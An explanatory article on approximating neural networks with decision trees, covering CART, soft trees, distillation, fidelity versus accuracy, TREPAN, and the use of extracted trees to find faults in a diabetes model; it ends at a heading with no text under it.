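# Decision trees that approximate deep networks: methods, fidelity and the accuracy-interpretability trade-off

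## Decision trees, neural networks and how well one copies the other

A decision tree makes a prediction through a sequence of simple tests, such as whether a loan applicant is older than 26. Each result sends the input down one branch, and the last branch gives the prediction. A person can follow and check every step. Deep neural networks usually predict better on images, sound and text, but they compute their answers with thousands to billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read in the same way. Researchers have tried to extract readable rules from trained networks since the late 1980s, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), and a decision tree is one form such rules can take. In the most common approach, a tree, called the surrogate tree, learns from the outputs of the network, called the teacher.

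A surrogate tree's purpose and our definition of a good copy partly determine how much we can learn from the tree about its teacher network and how much accuracy the tree loses.

### What a network computes

A network takes in a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the notation of Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, layer l computes

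a_l = φ(W_l a_{l−1} + b_l),

where a_{l−1} is the output of the layer before, W_l holds the weights, b_l holds the constants, and φ is the nonlinear function (often one that turns negative numbers into zero). In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent, a long run of small steps that each reduce the error on the training examples.

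The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and each number in them is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, explain why these units are hard to interpret. One can see what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and how a unit in the last one affects the output. For units in the layers between, both causes and effects are hard to describe in meaningful terms. A unit's effect also depends on all the other units in its layer, so studying it alone reveals little. Networks rely on a very large number of weak statistical regularities, some real and some accidents of the training sample, and nothing in the network distinguishes the two.

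Single units have remained hard to interpret in later work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. Interpretability researchers have therefore moved towards studying patterns spread across many neurons. Frosst and Hinton stopped trying to interpret the units and instead trained a different kind of model to reproduce what the network does.

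### How CART grows a tree

Marton gives an example of a small decision tree trained on simulated bank data. The root tests whether applicants already have a loan with the bank, and those who do are refused credit. The next test is whether the account balance is at least 10,354.5, and applicants with less are also refused. The last test is whether the applicant is older than 26.5, and those who are get approved. This is a hard tree because every applicant follows exactly one path from the root to an end point, or leaf. Each path can also be read as a rule, such as "if an applicant has no loan with the bank, has a balance of at least 10,354.5 and is older than 26.5, approve credit".

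The standard way to grow such a tree from data is CART ("classification and regression trees"), which dates from 1984. CART is a greedy algorithm, which means it chooses the split that gives the largest immediate improvement and never revises an earlier choice. It scores every available split at each node, keeps the best one, and repeats the process on the two resulting groups. Growth stops when a group contains a single class, no useful split remains, or the tree reaches a size limit set by the user.

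For classification the score is usually the Gini impurity. If p_c is the proportion of class c in a group, the impurity is 1 − Σ p_c². A group with only one class scores 0, and an even mix of two classes scores 0.5. Marton works through a split on twenty invented Titanic passengers, seven of whom survived:

- Before any split, the impurity is 1 − (7/20)² − (13/20)² = 0.455.
- Splitting at age 18.5 puts four passengers in the younger group, of whom three survived. Its impurity is 1 − (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 0.375.
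- The older group has sixteen passengers, of whom four survived. Its impurity is 1 − (4/16)² − (12/16)² = 0.375.
- The average, weighted by group size, is 0.375, so the split lowers impurity by 0.080.

No other age threshold does as well, and splitting by low or high fare barely lowers impurity, so CART puts age at the root. The finished tree has four splits and classifies 85% of the twenty passengers correctly. A genetic algorithm, which evolves whole trees instead of choosing one split at a time, found a tree with fare at the root and five splits that reaches 95%. Fare is of little use alone but helps in combination with age, which a greedy procedure misses because it evaluates one split at a time. Marton designed the data to expose this weakness, and both percentages are accuracy on the training examples, so the example shows that greedy growth can miss a better tree but not how often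 it does.

A more stubborn problem is that every split divides the data, so a node near the bottom of the tree has few examples to learn from. A balanced binary tree of depth d has 2^d leaves. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves with about 234 images each on average. At depth 16 there are 65,536 leaves, more than one per image. A split chosen on a handful of examples mostly fits their peculiarities, and Frosst and Hinton conclude that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the depth. A hidden unit in a neural network avoids this problem because all the training data passes through it. A teacher network can help a tree most directly here by labeling as many new inputs as are supplied.

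### Oblique splits and soft trees

Each test so far compares one feature with a threshold τ, as in x_i ≥ τ. On a plot of the data, these axis-aligned splits draw lines parallel to the axes. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of many features with a threshold, w·x ≥ τ, and can draw a line at any angle. One oblique split can replace a long staircase of axis-aligned ones, so oblique trees are often smaller. They are also harder to grow greedily. CART can try every threshold on every feature, but there are far too many possible weighted sums to try them all, as *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* points out.

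Oblique splits can be very hard to read. On MNIST, a single oblique split has one weight for each of 784 pixels. This may be tolerable for images, since one can print the weights as a picture, but few people can hold in mind a weighted sum of thirty terms from a table of medical measurements.

Trees also differ in whether an input follows only one branch at each node. In a soft tree, each node assigns a probability to each branch, typically using p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The path probability of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities leading to it. If an input goes right at the root with probability 0.8 and right again at the next node with probability 0.9, the leaf at the end has path probability 0.72, and the other leaves share the remaining 0.28. Each leaf holds a fixed distribution over the classes. The tree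 outputs either the average of these distributions, weighted by path probability, or the distribution at the most probable leaf. Averaging gave Frosst and Hinton marginally better accuracy, but they used the most probable leaf because explaining an averaged output requires including every node in the tree.

Researchers accept soft branches because they allow a tree to be trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, whereas a hard split jumps from one branch to the other. With soft branches, one can fix the size of the tree in advance and adjust all its nodes together, as in a network. Soft trees usually have oblique splits, but hard trees can have them too.

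### Distillation and soft targets

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, instead of or as well as the true labels. Its two main uses, according to Boix-Adserà (2024) in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, are making large models cheaper to run and making opaque ones easier to study. Most later work builds on the version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who observed that a classifier's probabilities for the wrong answers carry information. A good network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The full set of probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets, contains this information, which is missing from the label "BMW" alone.

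Often the informative probabilities are so small that they barely affect training. The remedy is a temperature T in the softmax:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the logit for class i. Suppose the logits for car, truck and carrot are 4.55, 1.39 and 0. At the normal setting, T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. At T = 3, one divides each logit by three before taking exponentials, and the probabilities become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, the same softened figures that *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives for a three-class case. The order has not changed, but the gap between truck and carrot now has some weight in training. The student, as the learning model is called, trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to T = 1 for use. Hinton and colleagues also found it helpful to add a second, usually smaller, term to the training objective for the true labels.

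Their experiments transferred knowledge between neural networks and did not use trees. On the MNIST test set, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. In another test, they removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single constant for that class, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its information about 3s came entirely from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

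The best temperature depends on the size of the student, which matters for trees because they are often small. When Hinton and colleagues cut the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher ones, whereas a student with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. They suggest that a student too small to capture all of the teacher's knowledge does better if it can ignore the least likely classes.

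A soft tree can learn from soft targets directly, since its leaves hold probabilities. An ordinary CART classification tree needs one class per example, so the simplest approach is to label each input with the teacher's most probable class. This discards the rest of the teacher's probabilities, but the teacher can still label as many inputs as needed. Those inputs have to be chosen, and the distribution they are drawn from is called the query distribution. The tree can only learn how the teacher behaves on inputs that this distribution covers.

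### What the tree is for

In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) distinguished extracting rules *for* neural networks from extracting rules *using* neural networks, two goals that earlier work had conflated. The same distinction applies to trees.

A tree can be used to explain a network that stays in use. A bank, for example, might keep scoring applicants with its network and use the tree to find out what the network responds to. The tree is then judged by how closely it agrees with the network. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, calls it "an actively bad result" if the tree generalises better than the network, because such a tree may hide the network's limitations.

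In the other case, the tree replaces the network, which serves only to help train a better tree. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree is an example, since they use the tree as the model at test time. The tree is judged by how often its answers are correct, so disagreeing with the network does no harm when the network is wrong.

Zhou's pair does not cover a more recent arrangement, in which the tree becomes part of the network. Neural-Backed Decision Trees, for example, keep all the layers before the last one (the backbone) and turn the final layer into a decision tree. The combined system is the deployed model, so there is no separate network that the tree could copy inaccurately. But the tree's tests apply to the backbone's output, which is no easier to interpret than before.

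Bewley, following Zhou, holds that there is no coherent halfway point between explaining a network and replacing it, and that much confusion comes from training a tree for one purpose and scoring it for the other. This seems right as advice about scoring. How much the two goals differ in practice depends on how often the network is wrong, and one can calculate this exactly.

### Fidelity and accuracy

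Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the tree gives the same output as its teacher. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the correct answer. When the teacher is wrong about an input, the tree can match the teacher or give the correct answer, but not both.

On a two-class task, a network with 90% accuracy classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. A tree with 90% fidelity to that network disagrees with it on 100 of the 1,000. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. The tree's number of correct answers is therefore 900, minus the disagreements where the network was right, plus those where it was wrong. The tree's accuracy thus depends on which inputs the two disagree on.

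| Where the 100 disagreements fall | Network right | Network wrong | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the network's correct answers | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| In proportion to its right and wrong answers | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| All on its errors | 0 | 100 | 100% |

So the same fidelity score is compatible with any accuracy from 80% to 100%. The tree in the bottom row would be an excellent replacement for the network, but a nearly useless explanation for anyone looking for the network's faults, because it reproduces none of them.

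If the network's accuracy is a and the tree's fidelity to it is f (both at least one half), the tree's accuracy lies between a + f − 1 and 1 − |a − f|. This range narrows quickly as the network improves. If a is 99% and f is 95%, the tree's accuracy must lie between 94% and 96%, so choosing between fidelity and accuracy has little practical effect on the totals. The conflict that Zhou identified therefore matters much more for mediocre networks than for very good ones. With more than two classes the limits stay the same, but the tree can disagree with one of the network's errors and still be wrong.

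A single fidelity figure also averages over the whole tree. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses the fidelity at each leaf, which is the estimated probability that the network gives the same prediction as that leaf for the inputs that reach it. A tree with 90% fidelity overall can contain a leaf with only 60%, and someone who wants to know why the network refused a particular applicant needs the fidelity of the leaf that applicant reaches.

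For replacement trees, a useful number is the share of the gap closed:

(accuracy of distilled tree − accuracy of directly trained tree) / (accuracy of network − accuracy of directly trained tree).

Frosst and Hinton's soft tree reached 94.45% accuracy on MNIST when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when trained with the help of a network that scored 99.21%. That help closed 2.31 of the 4.76 percentage points between the tree and the network, or 49% of the gap. The same calculation on test errors for the two networks of Hinton and colleagues gives 72/79, or 91%. This measure depends heavily on the baseline. The small network that made 146 errors was trained without regularisation (measures that limit overfitting), and a better-tuned one would have left a smaller gap.

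### Size, and the word "interpretable"

The remaining quantity, readability, has no agreed definition. Vidal and Ferry (2026) say so in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, while noting general agreement that decision trees are comprehensible if they are small enough. As a stand-in for readability, researchers measure either the size of the tree or how well people perform a task with its help.

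Tree size is easy to measure, usually by depth (the largest number of tests on any path), the number of leaves or the total number of nodes, which for a binary tree with L leaves is 2L − 1. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) also counts the different features used. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, uses total node count because human judgements of comprehensibility lack consensus and are nearly impossible to standardise across different kinds of model. But node count does not reflect how complex each node is. A full binary tree of depth 8 has 511 nodes, of which 255 are tests, whether it is oblique or axis-aligned. On MNIST, the oblique tree has 784 weights and a constant in each test, about 200,000 numbers in all, while the axis-aligned tree has one feature and one threshold in each test, or 510 in all.

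A smaller tree is not necessarily clearer to the person reading it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) accepts formal measures such as sparsity mainly where experiments with people have validated them, and it leaves open which measures qualify. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found in tests with analysts that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, and that none of the standard formal criteria was associated with greater clarity. Those explanations were Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input feature, so the result does not transfer directly to trees. Still, it means that a low node count is weak evidence of readability until someone has watched people use the tree.

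## TREPAN: growing a tree by questioning a network

The earliest methods for extracting rules from networks mostly looked for if-then rules that hold for every possible input. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the example of a unit with five yes-or-no inputs, weighted 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit outputs "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds 9. If the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, the sum is at least 10 whatever the other two are. So "if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then yes" is a valid rule, and two more rules complete the description of the unit.

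This kind of search becomes unmanageable as inputs are added, because a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. That allows 3ⁿ possible rules for n inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁰ for 64. Some researchers therefore searched only for short rules. Others extracted rules for each hidden unit separately and combined them, which works only if every unit is close to fully on or fully off. Many of these methods also needed a special architecture or training procedure. Towell and Shavlik, who worked with networks built from hand-written rules, called rule extraction "an extremely difficult task for arbitrarily-configured networks".

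TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem. The function to be learned is the network's input-output behaviour, and TREPAN does not use the network's internals.

### The network as an oracle

In learning theory, an oracle is a source that returns the right class for any input the learner submits. TREPAN's oracle is the network, so the right class is whatever the network outputs. Because the algorithm uses only these outputs, it works with any architecture or training method, and with models that are not neural networks.

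TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's classifications. It then grows a tree from the root down, much as CART does, but generates extra inputs when too few training examples reach a node. In the 1995 experiments it considered at least 1,000 inputs before each split, so if only 40 training examples reached a node, TREPAN generated 960 more and ran the network on them to get their labels.

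The synthetic inputs for a node must satisfy every test on the path from the root to that node. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its marginal distribution, which is the distribution of its values in the training data regardless of the other features. For a feature with a few possible values, it uses the observed frequencies. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve on each observed value and samples from the sum of the curves. It restricts these distributions to values that pass the tests on the path. In the bank example, synthetic applicants at a node below "no existing loan" and "balance at least 10,354.5" would all meet those two conditions, but their ages would come from the full range.

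A small tree usually cannot match a network everywhere, so it should match the network best where real data are likely to occur. For this reason, Craven rejected the simpler option of sampling uniformly from all possible inputs.

### Tests that count conditions

TREPAN uses m-of-n tests instead of axis-aligned splits. An m-of-n test lists n conditions and passes any input that meets at least m of them. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} passes an input if a is true and b is false, if a and c are both true, or if b is false and c is true.

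One of the trees in Craven's thesis, extracted from a network that diagnoses heart disease, has a 4-of-10 test at its root. The ten conditions include being female, having no angina during exercise, having a normal resting electrocardiogram and having a normal exercise test. A patient who meets at least four of the ten is labeled "okay" immediately, and a patient who meets fewer goes on to further tests. Some of the conditions exclude each other, such as two types of chest pain, but a patient could still meet 155 different sets of four. An ordinary tree would need many branches to express the same rule.

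There are too many m-of-n tests to try them all, so TREPAN builds one greedily. It starts with the single condition that best separates the network's classes, using a score that serves the same purpose as Gini impurity. It then tries adding a condition, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. From 2-of-{a, b} it can move to 2-of-{a, b, c}, which is easier to pass, or to 3-of-{a, b, c}, which is harder. It keeps changes that improve the score. The thesis version also requires each change to make a statistically significant difference to how the test divides the inputs, which stops TREPAN from adding conditions for tiny gains.

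M-of-n tests make sampling harder because an input can satisfy them in many ways. Craven gives the example of a path that requires x₁ > 0.4 and then 1-of-{x₁ < 0.6, x₂ true}, where x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ is true half the time. Given the first requirement, the two conditions in the second have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one of them to enforce, with chances in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and then draws the remaining values freely. This only approximates the correct conditional distribution, although Craven describes the result as a sample from it. In this example, x₂ comes out true 80% of the time instead of the correct 75%. TREPAN also never uses a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path, since finding an input that satisfies several overlapping tests can be computationally very hard.

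### Which node to split next, and when to stop

CART can split its nodes in any order, because it stops for reasons that concern each node alone. TREPAN has a limit on the size of the whole tree, so the order matters. It always expands the node n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose a partly grown tree has three leaves:

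| Leaf | reach | fidelity | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

TREPAN expands B, even though C matches the network less often. Each value of f is the share of all inputs that reach that leaf and are classified differently by the tree and the network. The three values add up to 0.13, so the tree's fidelity is 87%. A subtree at B that always matched the network would raise it to 93%.

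TREPAN stops growing the tree at a node when the node almost certainly contains a single class. It queries the network until the probability that p_c < 1 − ε is below δ, where p_c is the true proportion of the most common class at the node. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. By the formula in the thesis, the number of inputs that must all receive the same class is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z is 1.645 for a 5% risk, so 52 inputs are enough. If the network assigns any of them a different class, the node remains open for splitting.

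The other stopping rule is a user-set limit on the tree's size. In the 1995 experiments, the limit was 15 internal nodes (nodes with a test), the number in a complete binary tree of depth four.

### The 1995 results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class problems:

- Heart: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients from 13 features.
- Promoters: recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, in 468 sequences with 57 features.
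- Protein coding: recognising DNA that codes for proteins, with 20,000 examples and 64 features.
- Voting: predicting the party of 435 members of the US Congress from 15 votes, after removing one vote to make the task harder.

The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik trained two kinds of tree directly on the true labels: C4.5, a standard greedy algorithm similar to CART, and ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n tests. All figures below except those in the last column are percentages on test data, averaged over several splits of the data.

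| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Share of gap to C4.5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 80% |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 52% |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 29% |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 53% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly trained tree on every data set, and significantly so on all but promoters. ID2-of-3 uses the same kind of test as TREPAN, so its poor results on promoters and voting suggest that TREPAN's advantage comes from the network's answers as well as the richer tests.

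The promoter tree has a higher accuracy (87.6%) than fidelity (85.7%), so it must correct some of the network's errors. The tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of inputs, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right each time. The tree is 3 points less accurate overall, so the disagreements comprise about 8.7% of inputs where the network is right and about 5.7% where the tree is right. The network is wrong on only 9.4% of inputs, which means that the tree fails to reproduce about 60% of its errors and would be a poor guide to the network's faults. On heart, the tree fails to reproduce only about 10% of the network's errors.

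The trees were small by node count, but less so by the number of conditions in their tests, which Craven and Shavlik call symbols. An ordinary split counts as one symbol, and an m-of-n test counts as n.

| Data set | C4.5 nodes (and symbols) | TREPAN nodes | TREPAN symbols | ID2-of-3 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 17.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 47.5 |
| Protein coding | 155.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 455.3 |
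| Voting | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.8 | 77.3 |

Craven and Shavlik conclude that their trees are as comprehensible as conventional ones. TREPAN's protein-coding tree is much smaller than C4.5's, but it closed the smallest share of the gap. On promoters, TREPAN used fewer nodes than C4.5 but twice as many symbols.

### More queries and larger tests

For the thesis, Craven raised the minimum sample from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs per node, searched more widely for m-of-n tests and allowed up to 31 internal nodes. TREPAN's accuracy on protein coding rose to 93.1%, which closed 73% of the gap to a slightly better C4.5 tree. The new trees had no more nodes than before (9.0 on average) but about twice as many symbols (70.5). One of them consists of two tests, 11-of-13 and 14-of-28. On promoters, the thesis version of TREPAN averaged 105.5 symbols and 87.4% accuracy, compared with 7.0 symbols and 85.0% for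 C4.5. Trees that large are probably harder to read than C4.5's. Craven explains their size by saying that the promoter networks give significant weight to many of the 57 features, which a small tree cannot express.

The thesis also added new tasks, and TREPAN did not perform best on all of them. On NETtalk, which involves predicting the stress of letters in English words, an improved ID2-of-3 reached 85.3% without using a network, against 83.9% for TREPAN. Craven attributes the gap largely to the limit on tree size.

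In two other tasks, counting the disagreements between tree and network exaggerates their importance. A tree with four tests chose the same action as a simulated-elevator controller network in about 90% of states, and most of the disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing as almost equally good. A tree with five tests agreed with an exchange-rate network on only about 80% of days, but simulated trading on the tree's predictions earned nearly the same profit as trading on the network's.

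### What the synthetic inputs contribute

Craven also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time to see which mattered. Growing the tree level by level instead of best-first made almost no difference to fidelity. The main benefit of best-first growth is that the user can stop at any number of nodes. Removing m-of-n tests lowered fidelity for a given number of nodes in most domains, but comparing trees by node count favours m-of-n tests because each can contain many conditions.

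The synthetic inputs had mixed effects. Removing them lowered fidelity on heart, promoters and NETtalk and hardly changed it on protein coding and voting. Sampling them uniformly instead of from the marginals lowered fidelity on heart, NETtalk and especially a task of diagnosing faults in telephone lines. But TREPAN did best on the telephone task without synthetic inputs, and removing them raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%.

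Craven attributes this to dependencies among the features of the telephone data, which marginal distributions ignore. In a bank's data, sampling each feature from its marginal distribution could produce a nineteen-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job. The network will classify this applicant despite never having trained on anyone similar, and a tree that uses its limited nodes on such cases has fewer left for real ones. Re-estimating the marginals at individual nodes captures some of the dependencies, but it made no visible difference in Craven's tests. Later methods sample from a mixture model fitted to the data, which can represent correlations between features, though fidelity still depends on the query distribution.

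This weakness also limits how far the 1995 results extend to deep learning. TREPAN can query a network of any depth, but Craven's protein-coding networks had about 2,600 parameters, and the ensembles of twenty networks in the telephone task had only about 11,000 in total. All the data were short lists of meaningful features. For photographs, drawing each pixel independently would produce noise, and a test on a few individual pixels would mean little to a reader.

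These experiments also did not test whether people understood the trees. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, later tested this using a modified algorithm, Trepan Reloaded. It favours features tied to more general concepts in an ontology, a formal description of how the concepts in a field are related. In tasks from finance and medicine, people found its trees significantly easier to understand than standard TREPAN's, with little loss of fidelity. Counts of nodes and symbols do not measure which concepts a tree uses, although those concepts affect how easily people understand it.

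### What later methods kept

Most of TREPAN's successors kept the oracle but dropped the m-of-n tests, which *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) says make TREPAN harder to use on data with many features. One method in that survey uses TREPAN's sampling but grows an ordinary CART tree from the samples. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes a similar method, ANN-DT, which labels artificial data with the opaque model and grows a tree much as CART does.

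In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues added a guarantee that earlier practical methods lacked. If a tree makes few enough errors on a large enough random sample of the model's answers, its fidelity is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds only for the distribution from which the sample was drawn, and the proof assumes that some tree among those considered matches the model exactly. They used their algorithm, TREPAC, to examine occupational gender bias in BERT-family language models, which are far larger than any network in Craven's tests. The trees approximate only each model's behaviour on this question.

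The simplest version in use today has no synthetic inputs. State and colleagues train a network, record its predictions on the training data and fit a standard tree of depth 3 to them. This avoids unrealistic applicants but again leaves too few examples at the lower nodes, the problem TREPAN's queries were meant to solve.

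## Extracted trees used to find faults in diabetes and network-traffic models

TREPAN samples each feature separately, so its synthetic inputs can be unrealistic. Bastani, Kim and Bastani generated more realistic inputs in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) and used the resulting trees to look for faults in a model that predicts diabetes. In 2022, network-security researchers used another extraction method, Trustee, to look for faults in published classifiers of network traffic.

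Both groups found real faults. The trees alone would have been weak evidence, but the findings are credible because the researchers checked them against the data or the original model.

### Sampling inside a node's box

Bastani and colleagues begin by fitting a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped normal distributions) to the training data. The mixture treats the data as coming from K groups, each with its own mean and spread for every feature. The density of an input x is

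p(x) = Σ_j φ_j Π_i N(x_i; μ_ji, σ_ji),

where φ_j is the share of group j, and μ_ji and σ_ji are the mean and standard deviation of feature i in that group. Features are independent within a group, but they can still be correlated in the population as a whole because the groups differ.

Each test on the path to a node limits one feature from above or below. However long the path is, its tests reduce to at most one lower limit s_i and one upper limit t_i for each feature, so the inputs that reach a node fill a box. To sample from the mixture inside this box, the algorithm first picks a group with probability proportional to

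φ_j Π_i [Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the group's share multiplied by the fraction of the group inside the box. The algorithm then draws each feature from the group's Gaussian, truncated to the allowed interval.

Suppose 60% of a bank's applicants belong to a group with a mean age of 25, a standard deviation of 5 years and short job histories. The other 40% have a mean age of 50, a standard deviation of 10 years and long job histories. At a node for applicants aged 30 or under, the groups' weights are 0.6 × 0.841 = 0.505 and 0.4 × 0.023 = 0.009, so about 98% of the samples come from the younger group and have short job histories. Drawing job history from its marginal distribution would give 40% of these young applicants long job histories.

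Sampling directly inside the box also takes little computation, even for nodes that few inputs reach. Bastani and colleagues compared their method with born-again trees, a 1996 method by Breiman and Shang that uses rejection sampling, which draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches a node, getting 1,000 usable samples takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues call their approach active sampling because it generates new inputs where the tree has too few.

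### The greedy gain and the convergence theorem

The tree grows much as in CART, with the teacher's outputs as labels. If f is the teacher and C is the set of conditions that lead to a node, the impurity of the node is

H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²),

which is the Gini impurity multiplied by the probability of reaching the node. The gain from splitting feature i at threshold t is

G(i, t) = H(C) − H(C and x_i ≤ t) − H(C and x_i > t).

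The algorithm estimates these probabilities from n new samples and always splits the leaf with the largest gain. Like TREPAN, it may split a leaf that many inputs reach before splitting a more mixed leaf that fewer inputs reach, because of the factor Pr[C].

With unlimited samples, this procedure would produce what Bastani and colleagues call the exact greedy tree. They prove that for any ε and δ above zero there is a sample size for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree agrees with the exact greedy tree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The proof requires a continuous, bounded density on a bounded region and no exact ties between the best splits.

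Drawing more samples removes only the random error from each choice of split, so the theorem does not guarantee that the tree converges to the teacher. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so it divides the inputs into at most 16 boxes. If a network's decision boundary slants across several features, the tree will disagree with the network near that boundary no matter how many samples the algorithm draws. Greedy growth can also miss a better tree of the same size. The theorem applies to agreement on inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, which may differ from real patients.

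### Fidelity and stability

Bastani and colleagues measure fidelity in classification mostly with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true positives that the model finds). To measure fidelity, they treat the teacher's outputs as the correct answers. For the three neural networks trained to classify medical data, the results were:

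| Data set | Samples | Network's F1 on the true labels | Fidelity of extracted tree (F1) | Fidelity of CART tree (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The CART trees learned from the same teachers but only on the original training inputs, so the difference comes from the generated samples. The extracted trees also had higher fidelity in the other nine comparisons, which included random forests, regression tasks and control policies. But some of the gaps are small. If the test set contained 30% of the breast cancer data, a difference of 0.007 would be about one patient.

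The stability test compared ten trees extracted from the diabetes model, measuring how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position. The average was 0.52 with 2,000 samples per node and 0.67 with 20,000. Born-again trees scored only 0.22 and 0.25, gaining little because few of the extra samples reached the lower nodes. Even at 0.67, about a third of the splits differ on average between two trees extracted from the same model, so no single threshold deserves much weight.

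### The diabetes model

The diabetes teacher was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), not a neural network, and it predicted poorly. It classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes from 384 features covering diagnoses, prescriptions and demographics. Bastani and colleagues trained it on 404 patients and tested it on 174, and its F1 score was only 0.24. About 11.8% of patients had diabetes. If that rate held in the test set, labeling every patient as high risk would have scored 0.21. The extracted tree can therefore help find faults in the forest, but its rules are not medical knowledge.

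One part of the tree applies to patients over 50 with high cholesterol. It tests for several diagnoses, starting with a fungal infection of the nails, and classifies patients with any of them as low risk and patients with none as high risk. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that the diagnoses have no known relationship with diabetes risk, but suggested an explanation. Patients who have one of them have probably seen a doctor in the past year, and the doctor may have recommended ways to lower their risk. Patients who have not seen a doctor may not know they are at risk.

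Bastani and colleagues found that the pattern was statistically significant in both the patient data and the forest's predictions, so it was not an artifact of the extracted tree. A similar subtree appeared when they trained a forest on patients from another healthcare provider. To test the physician's explanation, they compared patients over 50 with high cholesterol by their number of earlier doctor visits. Those with no visits had a significantly higher risk of diabetes than those with one, although one would expect people who go to the doctor to be sicker. This result fits the physician's explanation much better than the idea that nail infections protect against diabetes, though it does not prove that medical advice made the difference.

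The fault matters if a hospital uses the forest to decide who gets preventive care. Some patients may look low-risk because a doctor is already helping them, and following the forest's predictions would mean ending that help.

A standard ranking of features by overall influence would not have shown this, because none of the diagnoses in the subtree was among the forest's 40 most influential features. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of +0.008 with high risk among all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. The tree showed the effect because it separates this group from other patients before testing for the diagnoses.

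### Whether people could read the tree

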